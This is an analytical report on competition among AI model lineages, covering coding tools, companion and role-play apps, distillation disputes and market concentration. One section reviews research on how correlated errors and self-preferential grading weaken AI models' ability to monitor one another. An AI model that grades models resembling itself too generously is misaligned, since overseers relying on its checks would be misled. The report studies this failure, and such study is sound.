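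By the end of November, Cursor had taken the lineage's name and become Grok Build, but it kept its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). The harness, customers and data survived all these changes, although Cursor's share of programmers fell by a third during the first half of the year, when Composer 2 and 2.5 came out. Its revenue nevertheless reached an annual rate of $2.7 billion.

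Moonshot may lose one of its most valuable derivatives for reasons unrelated to quality. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reported in November that Cursor had told two House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. If it does, a large amount of coding work will move from the Kimi lineage to Grok, and surveys of which tools programmers use will show no change except the name.

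## Companionship and role-play

A companion chatbot plays a persistent character that people talk to for company, collaborative storytelling or sexual conversation. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) contrasts it with an assistant, which is done once it has answered the question. A companion remembers earlier conversations and continues the relationship. Role-play is a broader term that also covers games and fiction.

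Companionship and role-play should be the uses most likely to support lineages that trail on the leaderboards. Programmers pay for capable models because mistakes break their software, but someone who wants a convincing pirate character or a sympathetic listener may not care how well a model does mathematics.

### Companion apps and hobbyists

Character.AI, the best-known companion app, lets people design characters for others to chat with. Its chief executive stated in a sworn court declaration that it had about 12 million monthly users in 2026, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on it (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* earlier reported 20 million users and 80 minutes. The app seems to have lost many users and kept its most active ones, though the two averages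 may not be comparable.

ChatGPT users spend about 215 minutes a month on it, according to Sensor Tower. If every Character.AI user spent two hours a day there, the app would get nearly a fifth as much total time as ChatGPT, with about 1 percent as many users. The true fraction is probably lower, because the two-hour average may cover only the days when people open the app.

Replika, launched in 2017, gives each user a single companion. Its founder said in 2024 that more than 30 million people had signed up, but sign-ups are a poor measure of current use. Character.AI has 12 million monthly users, about 7 percent of the 163 million people who have ever used it. If the same proportion held for Replika, it would have about 2 million monthly users. Chai, a smaller rival, had 1.4 million daily users and 11 employees when its co-founder spoke to the podcast Latent Space.

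Hobbyists often use free programs such as SillyTavern, which store characters and chats on the user's computer and send each message to whichever model the user picks. Some pay to use a model through OpenRouter. Others run an open-weight model at home, so no hosting company can count their use.

### Role-play on OpenRouter in 2025

Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play made up about 52 percent of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter in 2025, and programming 15 to 20 percent. Closed models handled most of the role-play at first, but their share fell quickly.

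| Share of role-play tokens | May 2025 | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | about 70% | 42% |
| Western open-weight models | 22% | 43% |
| Chinese open-weight models | 8% | about 15% |

The last figure is the remainder after subtracting the other two. It conflicts with a chart caption in the study, which describes Chinese and other open-weight models as roughly level, but the table fits the rest of the study better. Role-play was only about 33 percent of the use of Chinese open-weight models, so it must have been around 70 percent for Western ones for the average to be 52 percent.

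Of the large lineages, DeepSeek had the highest proportion of this kind of use. Role-play, casual chat and entertainment together often made up more than two-thirds of its tokens. Its share of role-play may also be larger than the table suggests, because the study sorts models by where their developers are based. Models from the German company TNG accounted for 1.13 trillion tokens over the year. Those tokens came mostly from models that merge DeepSeek's weights, which the study presumably counts as Western.

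Open-weight models specialized in role-play more than closed models did. If open-weight models had 30 percent of all tokens, the autumn shares imply that role-play was about 27 percent of all use on the platform and 16 percent of closed models' use. A token from an open-weight model was therefore about three times as likely to be role-play as one from a closed model. The estimate is rough because it combines averages from different months.

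The role-play category is loosely defined. Nearly 60 percent of its tokens were labeled as role-playing games and 15.4 percent as adult content. Aubakirova and colleagues count adult content as role-play in the study's PDF but list it separately in the web version. If adult content made up the same share of role-play on open-weight models as it did overall, excluding it would lower role-play's share of open-weight use from 52 to about 44 percent. The labels also come from customers who let OpenRouter classify their prompts in exchange for a discount. The discount attracts people who care about price and deters people who care about privacy, so role-players could be over- or underrepresented.

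Closed models lost 28 percentage points in about half a year, which is hard to reconcile with stable partitioning.

### What would survive a frontier competitor

Several of the differences between role-play and coding would stop mattering if a leading developer offered role-players its best model at DeepSeek's prices, with no more restrictions than an open-weight model.

If users don't mind a companion making things up, a weaker model can compete, but nobody has a reason to prefer it. Noam Shazeer, who co-founded Character.AI, told a16z, an investor in the company, that making things up was not a problem in an AI friend, and asked what standard people hold a comic book to. Role-players do care about qualities that benchmarks mostly don't measure. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that when Character.AI introduced its Pipsqueak 2 model in 2026, users complained about repetition, poor dialogue and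 overdramatic descriptions.

The comparison assumes equal prices, but it's doubtful that a leading developer would want to match DeepSeek's. Role-play on OpenRouter cost no more than the median of $0.73 per million tokens. Character.AI's revenue in August 2026 was $5.3 million, or 44 cents per monthly user. *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026) reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of the year. That is about $7 million a month on computing alone, more than the app earned in August. A developer that is short of chips can make far more money by serving programmers, and this may protect cheap models from competition more than any advantage in conversation does.

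Content rules are easier for a rival to change. Many closed developers restrict sexual or violent fiction, whereas anyone who has an open-weight model can train it to refuse less. But closed models had about 70 percent of role-play on OpenRouter in May 2025, so their rules can't have kept most role-players there away. Some developers have moved towards this market. xAI added a flirtatious animated companion to its Grok app in July 2025. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, but OpenAI later postponed it.

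A companion also has to stay in character for weeks. Pinkston (2025) describes how Character.AI used community feedback to train open-weight models for coherence, novelty and emotional intelligence. A newcomer would lack that feedback at first but could probably catch up, because Chai tested more than 100 outside models a week with a tiny staff, and ChatGPT has a much larger audience to learn from.

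That leaves attachment to a particular model, which a better or cheaper rival can't simply copy.

### GPT-4o and its users

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users objected, some because they missed the older model's warmth and some because they felt they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. In January 2026 it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT for good on February 13, and it kept to that decision despite protests.

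OpenAI justified the decision by saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But most users didn't pay for ChatGPT and couldn't choose it. If one user in twenty paid, the figure among those who had the choice would be about 2 percent. That is still a small minority, but ChatGPT has so many users that it could be hundreds of thousands of people.

The episode shows that demand for an old version can persist after a version with better benchmark scores is released. It is much weaker evidence about lineages, because someone who missed GPT-4o but carried on with GPT-5 stayed with OpenAI. Determining whether attachment protects a lineage would require data on how many people left ChatGPT and what they used instead.

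Replika's users had more success in 2023. The company removed erotic role-play that February, soon after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of risks to children. Users protested, and in March the company restored the feature for those who had joined before the change. It may have given way because these users were a large part of its business, whereas GPT-4o's admirers were a tiny part of OpenAI's.

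A developer can't withdraw open weights the way OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, but users of a companion app built on them can still lose access to the model. PiunikaWeb found that some Character.AI users preferred the plots from the app's older models, which they can use only as long as the company hosts them.

### Rules on minors

Families filed several lawsuits against Character.AI, saying that their children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In October 2025, the company began restricting open-ended chats for users under 18, and it eventually ended them. This closed its main product to an important group of users and may explain part of the fall from 20 to 12 million users.

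New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, California also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user should take a break and is talking to an AI. California's law defines a companion chatbot by its ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship, so a general assistant can qualify. The rules don't limit the market to specialists, and they probably favor large companies, which can spread the cost of age checks and safety staff over more customers.

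These laws apply to companies that operate chatbots, and no company operates a model that someone downloads and runs at home. Stricter rules could so lead some users, including teenagers the rules are meant to protect, to role-play with open-weight models instead. The evidence doesn't show how often this happens.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company's filings describe a business that would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs.

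Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 attorneys general then moved to block the sale of Character.AI's data, which they said included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. They also asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data from the sale. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, wants the court to pause the sale and points out that the Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy models before. WW International, for instance, had to destroy any models it had built with data from children under 13. A similar order could eliminate Character.AI's derivatives without affecting the open-weight families they came from.

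### The models behind the characters

Character.AI trained its first models from scratch. In August 2024 Google hired its founders and licensed its technology, according to *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (McKim, 2026). Character.AI said at the time that it would make more use of other developers' models alongside its own because so many were now available (quoted in Willison, 2024). Its own Kaiju models were designed to hold engaging conversations and run cheaply, but it moved towards open-weight models in 2025, according to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*. Futurism reported that the new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that year that the company had given up its founders' ambition to build superintelligence and relied more than ever on models such as DeepSeek and Llama.

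Chai made a similar choice by letting outside developers submit models for its app. Companion companies can evidently operate without their own model lineage. Few could afford to train one, given what Character.AI earned per user. Their customers add to the use of Llama or DeepSeek, usually without knowing it.

Parts of Character.AI's original lineage may survive elsewhere. In The Media Brain's *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, Anand described Google's licence as a way to improve Gemini. 杨 reports that Shazeer moved from Google to OpenAI in 2026, and that Disney hired Anand and about 65 technical staff before the bankruptcy. Disney also won the bidding for a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, at $20 million.

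Smirks and Pangs, a newly formed company, won Character.ai's app, brand and AI models with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court will consider both sales on December 7 and 8. If it approves them, adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but minors' accounts will not transfer. The product would then have survived a change of owner as well as of model lineage.

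Role-play is the clearest case of partitioning in these markets, but the division is between open-weight and closed models, and even that split shifted by 28 points in 2025. DeepSeek came closest to being a lineage with its own niche, but it no longer looks dependent on role-play, since by mid-2026 it was also taking personal-assistant work from Google. The demand for characters to talk to has been the most durable part of this market, and the companies that serve it can replace the underlying model whenever they find one that is cheaper or plays the part better.

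## How different the surviving models are

Several developers can survive while their models grow more alike, so market shares don't measure how different the models are. Models can differ in ownership, weights, behavior and errors, and a difference in one doesn't guarantee a difference in another. Cursor's Composer 2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had different owners, but Composer's weights began as a copy of Kimi's. GPT and Claude have different owners and separately trained weights, yet they may write similar answers or get the same trick question wrong.

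The kind of difference that matters depends on the risk. Separate ownership prevents one company from cutting off everybody's access, and separate weights limit the damage if someone has tampered with a popular parent model. Differences in behavior give customers a choice. But AI systems can catch one another's faults only if they make different mistakes.

### Similar answers to open questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended prompts based on real conversations, and reported detailed results for 25. They collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model and scored how close pairs of answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The average score between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and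 0.81 with GPT-4o.

That last comparison makes the models look more alike than they are, because two answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer baseline by comparing answers from the original study that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity score for these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72. Answers from the least similar models in the original study were therefore about as close as two answers with different ideas on one topic, and answers from the most similar models scored only about 0.1 higher.

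Schaeffer and colleagues did find some similarity that the new baseline didn't account for. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But this comparison uses repeated answers from the same model, so it is weak evidence that different developers' models have converged.

Neither study measured how much people's answers would overlap. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people, but suspected that language models had written most of them. When they asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for 750 metaphors about time, 80.5 percent of the answers used a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human respondents might well have used one too.

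### The same wrong answers

Shared mistakes are easier to measure, but they also need a baseline, since two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. If two models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and err independently, the expected share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong is:

E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two models with 90 percent accuracy should match in this way on 82 percent of questions, and two with 50 percent accuracy on half. A standard correction compares the observed share, O, with this expectation:

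κ = (O − E) / (1 − E)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would. If the two 90-percent models matched on 91 percent of questions, κ would be 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues refined this score in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their version counts different wrong answers as disagreement and includes each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, even though the score allowed for their accuracy.

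Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

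Having the same developer raised agreement by only 2 percentage points in the first dataset and 7 in the second. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two, but a match that close suggests a common origin.

Random guessing is too low a baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, it used the other 36 models to estimate how often the two would give the same wrong answer. Agreement beyond that level was much smaller, about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

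Excess agreement was also about 0.14 both for the model pairs whose answers to open-ended prompts were closest in meaning and for those furthest apart. Models that write similar things don't necessarily make similar mistakes, so the *Artificial Hivemind* results can't show whether models could check one another. Tieman and Markou predicted excess agreement better by compressing pairs of answers together, as a zip program does, to measure how many patterns of wording they shared. After they corrected for the mix of characters, the model pairs with the fewest shared patterns had about half as much excess agreement as those with the most.

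If all 38 models repeat the same myth, the baseline counts their agreement on it as expected. This helps to identify pairs that are unusually close, but a second model can't catch a myth that every model repeats. The raw rate of shared errors therefore matters more for safety.

### How many independent opinions

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned correlated errors into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding for example whether one followed from the other. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. If k models have an average error correlation of r, their votes are worth about as much as n independent ones:

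n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single model 71.8 percent, whereas independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94 percent. Kohli estimates that the difficulty of the questions explains only 7 to 14 percent of that shortfall. But people often disagree about such sentences, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

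Putting other studies' correlations into the same formula gives similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among three models forecasting 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used rough numerical estimates. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 practical calculations. It recommends combining the models because their failures partly differ, but its correlations are about as high as Kohli's.

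| Study | Task | Opinions combined | Error correlation | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Sentence judgments | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasts | 3 models | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Numerical estimates | 30 answers, each from a different model | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| *The ORCA Benchmark* | Calculations | 5 models | 0.38–0.65 | 1.4–2.0 |

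These numbers are not comparable with the effective number of lineages, which depends only on market shares. Nine lineages with equal shares have an effective number of 9, even if their models' votes are worth 2 independent votes.

### Training on another model's answers

Models from different developers may make similar mistakes because they were trained on much of the same text. Another possible cause is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

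The developer writes prompts that cover a skill it wants the student to learn, such as repairing software, and sends them to the teacher. It collects the answers, often with written-out reasoning, and may discard those that fail a check, such as programs that don't run. It then trains the student to predict the teacher's text token by token, which adjusts the student's weights to make its answers more like the teacher's. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts. The student never receives the teacher's weights, but it may learn mistakes that the checks missed.

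DeepSeek used distillation to make models that each belong to two lineages. In January 2025 it released its large reasoning model R1 along with six smaller models, which it made by fine-tuning four Qwen models and two Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The Qwen-based versions therefore have weights that started at Alibaba and a style of reasoning that came from DeepSeek.

Counting downloads by parent model credits these models to Qwen and Llama, while counting by publisher credits them to DeepSeek. This may partly explain why Lambert and Brand found Qwen far ahead of DeepSeek in downloads, while Longpre and colleagues found the reverse.

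### The accusations of 2026

DeepSeek could use Qwen and Llama openly because their developers had published the weights, but the disputes of 2026 were about closed models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had replied when TechInformed reported the accusation.

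In June, Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. An industry researcher said that distillation was widely used and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

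The next dispute concerned Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in mid-July. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop it. Randy Xia of Moonshot replied that Fable had come out on July 1, which would have left his company 15 days to copy it and train K3, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. But Artificial Analysis had ranked Fable 5 on June 9, so Moonshot may have had about five weeks. That is still very little time to train such a large model from scratch, but it might be enough to fine-tune one.

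Another Moonshot executive, 黄震昕, attributed K3's performance to original architecture and denied that the model was a distilled copy, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). OpenAI's Dean Ball, who criticized K3 on other grounds, conceded that distillation could not explain its performance. Researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence. In September, OpenAI nevertheless accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

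By then several American agencies had issued a joint advisory about Chinese distillation. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, said American companies used the same method, and threatened countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese developers (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic has long supported limits on chip exports to China. Its February post describes evidence such as network addresses and account data but doesn't include it. Even if every count is right, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the student models improved. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the examples it used to train its small R1 models. The millions of exchanges attributed to MiniMax and Alibaba could have had a much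 larger effect.

### Differences that remain

The models still differ despite copying. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to each prompt from 25 models and picked out the 50 most alike, which came from about 8 models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models, while if the models were completely distinct, the 50 most alike would all come from one. Style varies too. Some answers to the request for a metaphor about time offered several to choose from, and 5 of the 15 models produced most of those answers.

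The models also differ in what they refuse to do, as Hugging Face's security team found when it switched from Claude to a model from Z.ai. Differences in skill are less clear because developers take turns leading the benchmarks. Still, a model can lead overall and trail in software engineering.

Political differences can survive copying because developers choose them. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such subjects. If so, DeepSeek used a rival's model to make its own politically different. Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That claim supports Anthropic's case for restrictions, but it is plausible. A developer can collect a model's programming answers without collecting its refusals or stated values,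 so skills may spread between lineages more easily than values.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that mixing model families did not consistently make a panel's errors more diverse. Still, different models had an average error correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two versions of one Qwen model trained identically except for their random starting point. The study of numerical estimates found a similar gap, with correlations of 0.59 between answers from different models and 0.91 between repeated answers from one model.

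### Competition and mutual checking

Copying raises a follower's quality but also makes it compete more directly with the leader, and either effect can be larger. In the earlier Lotka–Volterra example, the leader had a potential population of 100, the follower had one of 80, and their overlap was 0.9. A rare follower had a growth factor of −0.125 and disappeared. If copying raises the follower's potential population to 95 and the overlap stays at 0.9, the growth factor becomes 1 − 0.9 × 100/95, or about +0.05, and the follower survives. If copying also raises the overlap to 0.98, the growth factor is about −0.03, and the follower still disappears, but about four times more slowly than without copying.

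Copying therefore helps a lineage last only if it closes the quality gap faster than it removes whatever made customers prefer the follower. Copying also makes the follower depend on its rival. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Models that make the same mistakes are less able to catch each other's errors, even if every lineage survives. Suppose two models each get 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1 percent of questions, and the second model would miss a tenth of the first one's mistakes. With Kohli's average correlation of 0.39, both would be wrong on 4.5 percent, and the second would miss almost half. These are errors on test questions, and two models that get the same questions wrong might still detect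 different signs of deception.

Models may also grade similar models too generously. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others. A Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51 percent on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Qwen model 41 percent. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy.

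A checker from another developer can still make the same errors as the model it checks, so the overlap has to be measured. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from Google's Gemma family shared as many errors with the main Qwen judge as Qwen auditors did. The largest improvement, 10 percentage points, came from combining two sizes of Qwen, one that tended to withhold a verdict and one that usually gave one.

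## What the six cases have in common

AI systems can check one another only if several lineages survive, and so far several have. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral, Meta and Alibaba each led at least one of these markets or rankings between 2023 and 2026, and all eight were still releasing new models in the second half of 2026. They may have reached a stable coexistence, or competition may be driving some of them out too slowly to see yet.

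| Case | Unit counted | Concentration | Turnover of versions | Turnover of lineages | Separate uses | Recovery from rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer assistants | Users, visits, sessions | Falling from a high level | Developers replace the models behind their apps | None at the top; ChatGPT has always led | Weak; most people use one assistant | Gemini and Claude grew, with better models or promotion |
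| Access to models | Tokens, spending | No clear trend by tokens; rising by business spending | Leaders last a few months | Three leaders in 2025 alone | Leaders differ by task, but they change | DeepSeek, with new models |
| Leaderboards | Votes, test scores | No clear trend; small leads | Very frequent | At least half of the changes bring a new developer | Some; different tests have different leaders | Google and Meta, with new models |
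| Open-weight families | New derivatives, downloads, tokens | Rising by derivatives; falling by tokens in 2025 | Frequent, though old versions stay in use | Three leaders in just over two years | By model size, but families can enter any size class | DeepSeek, with new models |
| Coding | Users, spending, code changes | Rising by spending | Most users move to the newest Claude | Claude leads by most measures | Weak; every large lineage does coding | Codex, a new product |
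| Role-play | Tokens, time | Unknown by lineage | Frequent, but some users miss old versions | Large shift from closed to open-weight models in 2025 | Strong, but between open-weight and closed models | None recorded |

The leaderboards and the market for access to models fit unsettled turnover best, because the lead keeps passing between developers. Role-play is closest to stable partitioning, although the boundary between open-weight and closed models moved a long way in 2025. New open-weight derivatives are converging on Qwen. Spending on coding tools is also converging, but on two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

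Consumer assistants fit none of the three hypotheses well. ChatGPT has led since 2022, so there has been no turnover at the top, but its share has fallen, which counts against convergence. Most people use one assistant for everything, which counts against partitioning. The pattern is probably best described as an early lead that is slowly shrinking.

No lineage clearly passes the rarity test. Nearly every small lineage that grew had a new model, a new product or heavier promotion. The exceptions are minor. Some DeepSeek customers returned to an unchanged product, and Llama kept about a tenth of new derivatives despite few new releases.

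The division between consumer and business customers is also fading. OpenAI used to depend mainly on consumers, but its president said in November 2026 that most of its revenue now came from businesses (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

### Where the measure changes the answer

These markets look less concentrated when analysts count people than when they count work. For example, the effective number of consumer assistants is above 3 when measured by users but 1.5 when measured by sessions, and the gap is even wider for coding tools.

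In two cases, the choice of measure also reverses the trend. During 2025, people who adapted open-weight models increasingly chose Qwen, while people who rented such models spread their token use across more model families.

The other reversal is in the market for access to models. By Menlo Ventures' estimates, business API spending became more concentrated on Anthropic and OpenAI, reducing the effective number of lineages from about 3.5 in 2025 to 2.5 in 2026. Over the same year, open-weight models' share of American businesses' tokens grew. For anyone who wants different AI systems to check each other, token share matters more than spending, at least until a developer can no longer afford to build its next model.

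### Growth can hide the losers

In a growing market, a lineage can lose share every year while its use still grows. If the market triples in a year and a lineage's share falls by 39 percent, its use grows by a factor of 3 × 0.61, or about 1.8. More generally, if the market grows by a factor of g, a lineage's use rises as long as its share falls by less than 1 − 1/g. OpenRouter's traffic grew 29-fold in the year to November 2026, so a lineage there could have lost 96 percent of its share and still processed more tokens than a year earlier.

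Similarly, OpenAI's revenue grew while its share of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic fell. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025. *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue* (Blake, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, so it must have been about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025. If OpenAI earned a third of its 2025 revenue in those six months, its share was 79 percent. By the third quarter of 2026, its share was 37 percent, with $10 billion to Anthropic's $16.8 billion. On the same assumption, OpenAI's quarterly revenue had more than quadrupled since the first half of 2025.

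Market growth helps explain why so few developers have failed, but not how customers are divided among them. If one lineage were better for everybody, its share would rise even in a growing market. Growth may also help small lineages directly, because new customers aren't yet used to another model.

A better test is what happens when growth stops. When ChatGPT and some of its rivals lost daily app users in the United States in June 2026, ChatGPT's share rose, as one would expect if growth had been protecting the weaker competitors. But the evidence covers only one month, and students may have needed chatbots less in the summer.

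More such tests may come soon. Anthropic's revenue grew about 2.5-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026 but only 45 percent in the third, according to figures in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). Williams thinks demand for its products could be nearing saturation. Landymore reported in August that spending on the company's flagship model was levelling off as customers found cheaper models good enough (*Nobody Wants Anthropic's Best AI Model Anymore*, 2026).

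### Money from investors

Customers pay for nearly all of Anthropic's costs but less than half of OpenAI's. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) puts OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 at about $13.5 billion, including stock compensation. Its $10 billion in revenue covered 43 percent of its costs. Anthropic lost $567 million and covered about 97 percent.

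An AI company's net loss can be much larger than what it loses by running its business. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from changes in the value of its financing instruments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026). The company had its first operating profit in the second quarter. OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025 on spending of $34 billion, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). An operating loss can't exceed spending, so the total must include financial items. OpenAI's operating loss, which is its spending minus its revenue, was about $21 billion.

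OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, so it could not operate at its current scale on revenue alone. But ChatGPT has more than a billion users, and much of the spending is meant to win future customers, so OpenAI's reliance on investors doesn't mean that its lineage is unwanted. OpenAI could cut that spending, but it would then probably train fewer new models, and business customers who follow the latest release might leave.

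Investors' money may not keep rivals level for much longer. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, while OpenAI was still trying to complete a $20 billion funding round in December. If investors increasingly back whichever developer is ahead, their money will speed up exclusion.

Anthropic's growth helps pay for a competing lineage, Grok. SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, and Gerut (2026) notes in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that this includes computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google. The revenue doesn't cover all of the business's spending, which included $16.44 billion in capital investment that quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

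Smaller developers have already dropped out. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes three "acquisitions-by-proxy" in 2024, in which a large company hired a start-up's leaders or licensed its technology without buying it. Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founders and most of its staff as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, as did Google with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of training was an important reason for these deals. Germany's Aleph Alpha later stopped developing large language models too, according to a news report reposted by Infinity Compliance.

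The leading developers have therefore coexisted while smaller ones have been driven out. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic topped Korinek and Vipra's ranking in November 2024, and all four were still competing two years later. The companies that gave up had neither a rich parent company nor enough paying customers, as the Allee effect would predict.

### Markets divided by country

Governments and local investors keep some developers in business for reasons other than market share. Fortune (2026) lists South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates among the countries trying to build "sovereign AI", local models that reduce dependence on American and Chinese technology. In April 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced plans to merge and serve this demand. The companies of Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, committed €500 million, according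 to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). Sacra lists the Canadian government among the new investors in Cohere's October funding round, which aimed to raise up to C$7 billion.

Cohere doesn't lead any of the six cases. Political demand can evidently sustain a lineage that hardly appears in usage records, so those records probably understate how many lineages will survive. Such a lineage would lose its protection if governments changed their minds.

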